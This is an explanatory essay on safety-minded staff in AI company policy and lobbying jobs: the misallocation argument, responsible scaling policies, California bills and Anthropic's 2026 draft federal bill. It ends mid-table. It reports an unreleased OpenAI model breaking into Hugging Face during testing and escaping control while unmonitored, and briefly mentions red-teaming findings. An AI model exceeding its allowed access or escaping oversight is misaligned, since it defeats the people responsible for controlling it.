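# Safety-minded people in AI company policy and lobbying jobs, and what AI governance gives up

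## Policy jobs at AI companies and the argument that they waste talent

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also employ people to work on law, regulation and governance. These policy jobs range from lobbying Congress to writing the rules the company uses to decide whether a new model is safe to release. They do not include technical safety research, which is work on the models themselves.

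Some people in AI company policy jobs are safety-minded, meaning that they choose jobs largely to reduce severe risks from AI, such as humans losing control of advanced systems. They could instead do independent work on AI governance in a government body, a university, a research institute or an advocacy group. People who worry about those risks disagree about whether they should. A company job gives them access to the technology and to the executives who decide what happens to it, but it also makes them employees of a business that could gain or lose a great deal of money depending on what the law requires. In *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance*, Anton Leicht and Dominik Hermle (2024) argued that the employer's financial stake far outweighs the advantage of access, and that the talent would do more good elsewhere. Very little research measures policy staff directly, so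 both sides rely mostly on company documents, personal accounts, and findings about technical staff or other industries.

### What the jobs consist of

Lobbying, or trying to influence legislators or officials on behalf of an employer or client, is the most familiar of these jobs. At OpenAI, the Global Affairs team does it. According to OpenAI's job advertisement, the *US Federal Affairs Lead, Global Affairs* plans the company's dealings with the White House and federal agencies, tracks executive actions and new rules, and supports OpenAI's leaders in meetings. A companion post, OpenAI's *US Congressional Lead, Global Affairs*, covers Congress.

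Anthropic's *Political Programs Lead* (2026), an advertisement from October 2, describes one such job more fully. The lead will run a "presidential engagement program" for the 2028 election, which involves mapping the likely candidates in both parties, briefing them and their advisers on AI policy, and preparing Anthropic's executives to meet them. The lead will also organise local supporters in priority states and manage the company's political giving, including a political action committee (a fund that pools donations for candidates) that employees pay into. The lead uses written criteria on AI safety and democratic governance to recommend which candidates to support, and sends the recommendations to the committee's board and company leadership. The lead's boss sets political strategy with that leadership, and lawyers help design every program.

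For this job, Anthropic requires experience in campaigns, parties or corporate political programs, a working knowledge of campaign finance rules, and a history of advising senior executives. Belief in the company's mission is only a preferred qualification, and it is listed last. A safety researcher with no campaign background would not get this job, so any talent it wastes is mostly not safety talent.

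Policy researchers write reports on how governments and companies should handle advanced AI, propose standards and comment on draft laws. OpenAI had a team doing this work under Miles Brundage, who joined from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford in 2018 and left in 2024. Google DeepMind hired Allan Dafoe, the founder of the Centre for the Governance of AI, in 2021 to work on long-term strategy and governance. Anthropic calls itself "equal parts research lab, policy think tank, and technology company", and its political programs have to fit the positions of its Policy team. It is much harder to see from outside how a research paper gets approved than how a campaign donation does.

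People in internal safety policy write the rules a company sets for itself. These rules specify which tests a model must undergo before release and which safeguards must be in place once it can do certain dangerous things. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 was the first well-known document of this type, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated "Responsible Scaling Officer" propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect some of the directors, and nobody outside the company's own structure has to agree.

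The remaining job is policy communications, which involves turning positions into public statements, articles, speeches and briefing material. At Anthropic, a Communications team does this alongside separate teams for policy and for federal and state lobbying, and the company expects its political programs to match its "public voice". Executives have the final say over that voice. In August 2026, Anthropic appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its first chief global affairs officer (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). He manages relations with the US government and with the countries where Anthropic is expanding, and reports directly to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, according to the Chinese finance site 中财网 (2026, *Anthropic任命前白宫官员应对特朗普AI监管挑战*).

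### Why safety advocates took these jobs

Moving from campaigning to lobbying for the companies became an ordinary career step in AI, though in most industries a campaigner would have to justify it. Leicht and Hermle attribute this to the field's history. People had speculated about AI for decades, but there was very little public expertise. Before about 2023, hardly anyone outside the companies and universities knew enough to say how to regulate the technology, and few politicians wanted to try. The labs became the place where people thought about AI in general, including its governance.

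*Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, a 2018 talk on the website of the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of whose members worry about AI), argued that states were ill-equipped to lead while the rules were still forming, and that private labs were better placed, perhaps best placed. People who believed this had a reason to join a lab's policy team, because they expected governance to happen there. There was also demand for such people. In 2023 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours wrote that labs often lacked the staff to develop good internal policies or to work out what to lobby governments for.

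Training programs now send people to both AI companies and independent employers. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, reported in its *Annual Report 2024* that its alumni had gone on to policy roles in government bodies, AI companies and civil society, and that applications for its main fellowship had grown more than a hundredfold in three years.

The shortage of places to do this work outside the companies has largely ended. Leicht and Hermle point to the surge of public interest after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which led governments to set up dedicated bodies and funders to back new institutes. Most of the following names come from the list of alternatives in 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a career review that the organisation has since revised:

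- government bodies: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office;
- think tanks: RAND, GovAI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology;
- nonprofit research organisations, many of which test models for dangerous abilities: METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI;
- academic groups at MIT, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, New York University and Berkeley.

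An employer that is independent of the AI companies can still have ties that draw criticism. Leicht points out in *Problems in the AI Eval Political Economy* that many organisations that test models share funders with the policy groups that campaign for such tests. Opponents can present that as a conflict of interest.

The companies have started to recruit elsewhere. According to 财联社 (Cailianshe), in *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), by October 2026 Anthropic had appointed at least two former Trump administration officials that year, one of them to its board, and OpenAI was hiring from the same pool. This movement of staff between government and the companies it regulates, known as the revolving door, is how established industries usually staff their Washington offices. Lobbying spending has also grown. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, reported that the two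 companies together spent a record $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* records a further spike across the industry in the third. The companies' policy teams increasingly resemble the government affairs department of any large company, which is roughly how Leicht and Hermle had said they should be seen.

### The misallocation argument

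The essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on July 29, 2024, according to an audio version by The Nonlinear Library. Leicht is now a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, according to ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*. Cuéllar ran the same organization before moving to Anthropic. Much of the essay concerns corporate structure and internal safety policies. Its argument about jobs has four premises.

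1. **Investors and competition force frontier companies to put profit first.** Training the best models takes enormous amounts of computing power, and only large technology firms and big investors can pay for it. They can also take it away. When OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft came close to walking off with most of the company's staff and computing power within hours. A company that held back for safety's sake, further than its legal liability required, would lose its backers to a less careful rival.
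2. **Policy teams can therefore advocate only what does not threaten profit.** Executives can veto a proposal, or starve the team that wrote it. Usually they won't need to. Employees can see what would put them at odds with the company, and they have salaries, shares, reputations and hopes of future influence to protect. Leicht and Hermle stress that nobody in the team has to be selfish or insincere for this to work.
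3. **The standing of these employees among safety advocates wins company positions undue trust.** Officials and campaigners hear a proposal from a respected former colleague, and examine it less closely than they would if it came from a lobbyist in another industry.
4. **The same people would achieve more in independent work,** where no employer has a product to protect.

If all four hold, safety-minded policy talent inside the companies is in the wrong place. They aren't equally well supported, though.

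A company's need for profit doesn't fully determine its policy positions. Leicht and Hermle grant that safe and reliable AI is often the best product to sell, and that companies sometimes favour rules that suit their own strengths or burden smaller competitors. So even a tightly controlled policy team can push for regulation that does little harm to its employer's business, and some of that regulation may be worth having. Anthropic, for example, publicly backed California's SB 53, which protects AI whistleblowers and requires high-revenue developers to report their safety standards and incidents, with fines of up to $1 million (中财网). This could be evidence that a company will support real constraints, or only that it will accept minor ones, since $1 million is very little to a firm whose coming share offering could value it at as much as $2 trillion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic is launching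 a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*). Both readings fit the premise of a commercial constraint about equally well, so a single endorsement can't settle how tight that constraint is.

The premise about trust undermines a common justification for taking ethically awkward jobs, replaceability, which holds that whoever else got the job would have done much of the same work. An ordinary lobbyist would bring no goodwill from safety advocates for the company to draw on. On that premise, the better someone's reputation in the safety community, the more harm they do by lending it to a company. The problem should also shrink as companies hire former officials and campaign professionals, whom few people would mistake for neutral advisers. Bruce Freed, who heads the Center for Political Accountability, told Forlini that Anthropic's presidential program looked like an effort aimed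 at "shaping or staving off government regulation or oversight". Leicht and Hermle thought company policy work deserved this kind of suspicion and was not getting it. The larger worry behind the premise is regulatory capture, in which industry influence produces policy that serves private interests against the public interest. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how this could happen in AI.

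The conclusion depends on the last premise, which has the least support. To say that talent is wasted is to say that people would achieve more elsewhere, and establishing that requires comparing what they achieve in the two settings. Leicht and Hermle don't attempt this comparison. They write only that the talent "could potentially be more effectively utilized in less constrained roles", a much weaker claim than those in the rest of the essay. Someone in a tightly constrained job could still achieve more than someone in a freer one who writes reports that no official reads. For that reason, a person could accept everything the essay says about profit and still take the company job.

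### Why technical research is exempt

Leicht and Hermle think technical safety research at AI companies remains valuable for safety-minded people to do. A model that follows instructions and behaves predictably is both safer and easier to sell, so the company and the safety advocate want much the same thing on technical questions. Their interests diverge only over policy, where the aim is to have an outside force compel the company to do what it would not do on its own.

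The exemption also weakens a common defence of the policy jobs, that safety-minded employees may blow the whistle on dangerous conduct and may shift a company's culture. Leicht and Hermle reply that technical staff can presumably do most of this already, so these benefits give no separate reason to join the lobbying team.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues against even technical work. One argument there is that helping Anthropic makes sense only for someone who trusts its leaders, and that without such trust the company is just another competitor in an arms race. If so, choosing between technical and policy work matters less than deciding whether to join at all.

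Leicht and Hermle don't consider internal safety policy a good use of talent. They regard responsible scaling policies as corporate guidelines that last only as long as management wants them to. They also dislike the idea of turning such a policy into law, because legislators would then start from an outline of what the companies might like the law to contain. And a published policy may persuade officials that the problem is already being handled. On their account, a person who drafts an excellent internal policy could still set back regulation.

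### The 80,000 Hours recommendation

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want their careers to do good, is softer in its recommendation on working at a frontier AI company, which is "it's complicated". It thinks such a job is the best thing some readers could do, but that other jobs at the same companies may be extremely harmful.

80,000 Hours favours "some" roles in governance research and advocacy, along with jobs designing and carrying out internal safety policies. The main reason is that someone who writes release rules from inside can talk to the people who will have to follow them and can see the systems the rules are for. 80,000 Hours adds that a role aimed directly at reducing risk can do so even when the company as a whole is making matters worse. It also rates these companies among the best places to build career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, reputation and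 savings that make later work more effective.

80,000 Hours is less favorable to communications jobs, which it groups with marketing, sales and fundraising as work that mainly helps the company succeed and so speeds up AI development. It would steer people away from these jobs unless they feel "awesome" about the company's leadership. It also doesn't think that hoping to influence a company's culture is a good main reason to join.

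80,000 Hours' endorsement of governance jobs is weaker than it first appears. In a footnote, it says governance staff often do useful work, citing their contribution to the US executive order on safe AI, but warns of conflicts of interest because the work amounts to companies shaping the rules for themselves and their competitors. President Trump revoked that order, the only concrete achievement cited, in January 2025. 80,000 Hours also has a connection to Anthropic, which it discloses. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's policy chief reports to her. This connection doesn't make the advice wrong, but it does mean that the advice doesn't come from a distant observer.

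80,000 Hours had also become less optimistic about these roles between editions of its review. In the original of June 2023, it saw high potential in "many" roles and guessed that many of the top labs would lobby for measures that reduce existential risk. The substantial revision of August 2024 refers to "some" roles and drops the guess about lobbying. It adds a warning that money and social pressure can make it harder to think objectively about risk, and a section on the "great alternatives" outside the companies. Much of this is consistent with Leicht and Hermle's essay, published only weeks earlier. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about governance research and internal safety policy. Leicht and Hermle think the whole problem is that a company is free to abandon its internal policies, while 80,000 Hours thinks a well-placed employee can still reduce risk through them.

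The recommendation is based on three surveys of people whom 80,000 Hours considers experts, and the organisation warns that the article may become outdated quickly. Edits since August 2024 have updated some names and links but not the recommendation. Its advice is about smaller and much less political teams than someone would join by taking a lobbying job at OpenAI or Anthropic at the end of 2026.

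## What policy staff can change from inside a company

Whether a safety-minded person should take one of these jobs depends a lot on what the job lets them change. They could try to change the company's conduct, the law, or what officials and the public believe about AI. Someone can have real influence over one of these and almost none over the others.

It is hard to tell who deserves credit for any of these changes. Outsiders can see that a company began publishing test results or backed a bill, but usually not who wanted it. The chief executive may have favoured it all along, or a regulator may have forced it. Good evidence would be a proposal that predates any outside pressure, an account from somebody with no stake in the credit, or a comparison of similar companies with and without safety-minded policy staff. Very little such evidence exists, and most of the record is participants' own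 accounts.

### The company's own conduct

To change how a company behaves, an employee first has to persuade someone who controls launches or budgets, and a good argument helps mostly at this stage. That person then has to set aside staff and time. Engineers have to carry out the idea while a release date approaches, and the practice has to outlast the people who started it.

The best-documented success is at OpenAI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that the policy teams he led started the company's external red teaming, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave. He also wrote that they drove its first several system cards, which are public reports on a model's abilities, risks and testing.

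*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. OpenAI began external red teaming with the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Testers found a class of "visual synonyms", innocent wording that still produced sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before deploying the system. Later testers found GPT-4o unintentionally imitating the user's voice. So the team's idea did affect the product, although the DALL-E finding changed the safeguards and not the decision to launch.

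Brundage's claim that his policy team was behind both initiatives is believable. It is specific, he made it in front of colleagues who could have contradicted him, and no law obliged OpenAI to do either thing. Executives had to agree, but they had a business reason to, since people trust a company's safety claims more when outsiders have done some of the testing. Independent support for the claim is limited. Ahmad and colleagues were describing their own employer's work, and one of them, Pamela Mishkin, had led a group inside Brundage's team. McKay's *Senior OpenAI Policy Leader Miles Brundage Departs the Company After Six Years* also credits Brundage with both initiatives, but it is a short news item about his announcement.

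Advice on bigger matters seems to have had less effect. In his last role, Brundage advised executives and the board on readiness for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work). He wrote that he had told them a fair amount about the gaps in readiness, that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, and that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial. Their agreement evidently wasn't enough to close the gaps. When he left, OpenAI moved most of his team to other teams.

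### The spread of written safety policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 is a bigger test, because other companies adopted something similar. It made if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards, and would pause development if it couldn't. OpenAI published its version that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts four more companies that later made the same promise, and twelve that had published a policy.

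Anthropic (2026) takes some credit for this in a review of its own record, and 80,000 Hours also thinks the policy "seems to have influenced" the two rivals. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes one way such influence spreads in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When a recruit picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He names no companies or practices, and he has an obvious interest in the story. If he is right, the pressure came from recruits whom rivals wanted to hire, and the policy staff who wrote the document only gave those recruits a practice to cite.

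Outsiders also had a large part in it. When Anthropic published the 2023 policy, it credited ARC Evals, the testing nonprofit now called METR, with originating the framework that inspired it. The British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November, and companies made the Seoul promises to governments. Somebody inside Anthropic still had to turn the idea into rules that executives would sign, but the most widely copied achievement of internal safety policy began at least partly as independent work.

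The policy did change Anthropic's conduct. The company says the need to comply pushed it to build better classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs) to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched on the stricter safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025.

The documents were weak across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and left it unclear who could veto a decision. Because the scores cover only the documents, a company could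 behave better or worse than its score suggests.

### What became of the policies

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the change did not lower any safeguards already in place. One reason Anthropic gave was that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, since models passed the quick biology tests but slower laboratory trials were inconclusive. It also said that Washington had turned against regulation and that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Semafor reported an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

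Anthropic has replaced the old commitments with a published roadmap of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding and grades itself on. It also promised risk reports every three to six months, with outside reviewers in certain circumstances. Anthropic's (2026) online version history lists four more revisions by July 8. The latest, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

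Karnofsky, the Coefficient Giving co-founder who now works at Anthropic, advocated the February change, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought the strategy of specific commitments had been a mistake, and he had not been at the company when it made them. This is about as clear a case as there is of a safety-minded employee helping to change a frontier company's policy, and the change was towards fewer binding promises. He may have been right, but his case shows that a sincere insider can argue for dropping the commitments that others count on insiders to defend.

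OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has fared worse. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI said the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building and would be rewritten. OpenAI had paused training for about two weeks, and it made closer monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% more computing. It had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what that model could do. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The old framework still had some effect during the rewrite. In September, OpenAI placed its Astra model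 at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, its first model at that level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that this level requires stronger safeguards. The August changes followed an accident, and nobody has shown that policy staff had asked for them beforehand.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause in releases is much narrower than the pause in development that the old policy could have required, and Amodei still considers stopping development infeasible and undesirable. Even so, Anthropic paused releases voluntarily nine months after giving up that requirement. On this evidence, the written policy now matters less than what the executives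 think.

### The law

Influencing legislation takes more steps. The employee first has to win the internal argument over the company's position. Lobbyists then present that position to officials, who also hear from many other people, and enough of those officials have to act on it. Later governments have to keep the resulting law in place. An employee who loses the internal argument could end up lobbying for the opposite position.

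President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is the achievement people most often credit to the companies. It required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. 80,000 Hours writes that AI companies were instrumental in it, but calls this "our impression" and doesn't describe who did what. Red teaming is a more concrete link. The order defined the term and led to federal guidelines on it, which according to Ahmad and colleagues drew partly on methods developed at labs like OpenAI. So a practice that policy staff had built inside a company may have reached federal officials as a working example. But red teaming is an old idea in military planning and computer security, so officials could have learned of it without OpenAI.

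Independent researchers had a hand in the order too. Politico reported in December 2023 that staff at RAND had helped to draft it.

California's SB 53 has outlasted the revoked order, and its history is easier to trace. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and state senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 along those lines in July. Three advocacy groups, including Encode, officially sponsored the bill, which in California means proposing it and campaigning for it. Anthropic endorsed it on September 8, days before the legislature passed it, and Newsom signed it on September 29.

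Other people had settled most of the bill's contents by the time Anthropic endorsed it. Anthropic's support probably still helped. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European arrangements as already compliant, and a leading developer's backing made it harder to argue that the bill was unworkable. Cuéllar, now Anthropic's global affairs chief, was one of the expert group's three leaders while he was at the Carnegie Endowment. He arguably did more to shape the law in that role than any Anthropic employee did.

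The internal safety policies may have mattered more here than the lobbying, because lawmakers found it easier to require a kind of document that companies already produced. Large developers now have to publish a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that the law's fines apply when a company violates its own, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. Because the text can have legal force, the people who write it have a new kind of influence, and company lawyers have a reason to keep it vague. Anthropic addresses the new laws partly through a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework", so breaking a promise in its better-known policy wouldn't necessarily break the law.

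In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI rules. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Amodei opposed the moratorium in the New York Times in June and called for a national transparency standard instead. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

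Anthropic's opposition made it harder to claim that the whole industry wanted the moratorium, but there is no good reason to think the vote would have gone differently without it. Forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors had also objected. The vote became lopsided only after a compromise between two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, collapsed the night before. Blackburn's main concerns were children's safety and protection for Tennessee's musicians. The vote also didn't settle the matter, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

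These episodes show that companies in much the same business can take different sides. In 2026, Anthropic again disagreed with other large firms, this time over a Massachusetts proposal to make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months (The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*). Something about Anthropic must explain the difference, whether its founders' beliefs, its staff or its place in the market. OpenAI employed respected safety-minded policy researchers for years and still asked for relief from state laws, which suggests that leadership matters more than the policy team.

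### Lobbying as help for allies

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, proposes that lobbyists do staff work for legislators who already agree with them. Many people imagine instead that a lobbyist's job is to change a politician's mind. On this theory, legislators need the help because they care about more issues than they have time for. Voting takes little effort, but drafting a bill, finding out what colleagues will accept and answering technical objections take a lot of staff work.

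Hall and Deardorff compared lobbyists' help to a matching grant. Suppose a senator's office has 100 hours to spend, and a lobbyist adds an hour of analysis for every hour the office puts into an AI bill. The office can now get 200 hours' worth of work on AI, but only 100 on anything else. The senator's opinions haven't changed, but AI has become a better use of the office's time. A senator with no interest in AI puts in no hours and gets nothing from the offer. The theory explains why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them, which is puzzling if their job is persuasion.

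This theory is encouraging for a safety expert, who can supply the grasp of the technology that an overworked legislative office lacks. Anthropic's head of federal affairs similarly described the draft AI bill the company circulated in 2026 as a response to policymakers who wanted to see its ideas in legislative language (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). But a company decides which bills its staff help with, and people can give the same kind of help without working for one. Wiener's office got much of its help on SB 53 from advocacy groups.

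### Whether lobbyists are paid for contacts or expertise

Two studies of American lobbying, neither of which covers AI, examined what clients pay lobbyists for. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, 2012) followed former congressional staff who had become lobbyists and compared the revenue each one generated before and after the politician they used to work for left Congress. The departure removes a contact without changing the lobbyist's knowledge of policy and procedure. Former Senate aides lost 24% of their revenue when their senator left. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been more senior or had sat on more powerful committees.

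Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, used lobbying disclosures to see which issues each lobbyist worked on and campaign donations to see which politicians they were close to. When a politician changed committees, many of the lobbyists connected to them switched issues too, whereas lobbyists who mainly sold expertise would be expected to stick to their subject. A politician's move from health to defence, say, would make a connected lobbyist more likely to work on defence. The study also found a group of specialists whom politicians of both parties listened to, but contacts earned a more consistent premium than expertise did.

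A safety expert without political experience can therefore expect to be the less valued kind of lobbyist, at least at first. The companies' hiring of former Trump officials fits this. But pay isn't the same as influence over policy, and the finding that both parties would listen to some specialists is encouraging for someone whose asset is knowledge. Expertise may also be more valuable in AI lobbying than it was on older subjects, because so few people in Congress understand AI. However, both studies used data that ended in 2008, and Blanes i Vidal and colleagues studied lobbyists at hired firms rather than a company's own staff. At a hired firm, a client can see what each lobbyist brings in.

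### Public debate

An employee who wants to influence public debate needs something worth publishing, permission to publish it, and readers who believe it despite where it came from. Insiders have an advantage in finding something worth publishing, since they see new models and test results first. Brundage says his teams published influential work on the effects of language models, on regulating frontier AI, and on compute governance, which means steering AI development through control over computer chips. He gives no measure of that influence. Getting permission and being believed proved harder, and he left OpenAI partly to publish more freely and to be less biased.

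The company can also change its account of the work later. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for months over worries about misuse, which started an argument among researchers about when to publish powerful models. In 2025 OpenAI described that release in a post on its approach to safety, and Brundage accused the company of "rewriting history". According to Fortune (2025), he argued that the post pushed the company towards releasing models unless there was conclusive evidence of immediate danger. Brundage had already left OpenAI, and a current employee would have found it much harder to make this criticism.

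Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed one of its capability thresholds, the company could use the evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act. In 2026 it concluded that this mostly hadn't happened, because it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that uncertainty made "a weak external case".

### The bargaining power of policy staff

Technical researchers have power that doesn't depend on persuading anyone. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary from early 2025 by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, attributes this to supply and demand. One technologist told its author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and standout researchers were getting $5 million a year or more. A lab that loses such people may not recover. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave en masse and got Sam Altman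 reinstated as chief executive.

Even these researchers have limited power. According to the Brookings piece, no single employee could probably stop a release, since executives control the budgets, and those who resign in protest are replaced, often by people with similar ideas. Scarce staff also don't necessarily use their power for safety. The 2023 threat reversed a decision by the board whose job was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit.

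Policy staff have less leverage from the possibility that they might quit than the people who train models do. Many people have the campaign experience that Anthropic wants for its political jobs, and a company can keep training models after a lobbyist leaves. Staff who write internal safety rules are harder to replace, and 80,000 Hours thinks such roles can be very hard to fill. A well-known safety advocate can also embarrass a company by resigning, though 80,000 Hours expects protest and resignation to make no difference in many cases.

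Policy staff can find allies among the researchers. Executives who need those researchers will think harder before dropping a safety rule the researchers care about. Anthropic should be the best place to try this, since according to Amodei many recruits chose it for its responsible practices, but the company still dropped its commitment to pause.

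## How far commercial interest sets a company's policy positions

Anyone who accepted the misallocation argument would have expected Anthropic's commitment to pause not to last. The argument's first two premises are that frontier AI companies have to put profit first and that their policy teams can advocate only policies that don't threaten profit. A company's positions on legislation test these premises better than its internal rules do, because anyone can compare one bill with another. The best test so far is a federal bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated in Congress in 2026.

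### Veto, budget and anticipation

An employer can limit policy work by vetoing it. An executive refuses to publish a proposal, or sends it to lawyers who take out the most important part. The author at least knows they lost, and can argue again or resign.

Cutting a team's budget is slower than forbidding its work and easier to deny. The team gets no new staff and no time with the people who would have to act on its advice. The best-known example involves technical researchers. In 2023 OpenAI promised its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Policy researchers need little computing power, so a company would more likely withhold access and attention from them.

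Staff can also limit themselves by learning what managers will accept and then proposing only that. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. For example, an analyst who thinks the government should license frontier models, but expects the leadership to hate the idea, might write a paper on reporting standards instead. The analyst may think of this as picking battles, but an outsider couldn't tell the paper from one by somebody who prefers reporting standards. The second premise depends mostly on this self-restraint, which is the hardest of these limits to detect because it leaves no rejected draft.

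### Anthropic's letter on SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety protocol. The protocol had to describe the company's tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and specify when the company would shut a model down completely. As *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments* points out, the state attorney general could have sued to enforce any provision of the bill. The attorney general could therefore have sued a company over a worthless protocol before its model hurt anyone.

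In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to legislators that it would support the bill if they amended it. It wanted the attorney general to sue mainly when a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, with the quality of the company's protocol counting for or against it. Before any harm, the state could still pursue a company that had no protocol or lied about it, but the company would decide what the protocol contained. Anthropic also wanted to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so detailed rules would probably be wrong, while the threat of liability would push companies to find out.

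Legislators took much of this advice in August. They removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, but kept the power to ask a court to halt a dangerous activity. They also replaced the agency with a smaller board. Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it in September.

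Anthropic had weakened the bill's enforcement and helped to remove a regulator it would have had to answer to, as one would expect if profit determined its positions. But the amended bill would still have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits, and its largest competitors wanted the bill to fail, so staying silent would have served its commercial interests better than writing to the governor.

### The 2026 draft and the FRONTIER Act

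Anthropic's federal draft grew out of its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, which proposed that governments should be able to block dangerous models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the timing was deliberate. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was fighting the Pentagon in court over its blacklisting as a supply chain risk. Congress was also negotiating over preemption (overriding state laws with a federal one). Anthropic's federal affairs team turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it with a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on October 16.

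*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

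Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. They had developed the act as part of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) and *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), describe further terms of Anthropic's draft.

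| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 people killed or seriously injured | The same |
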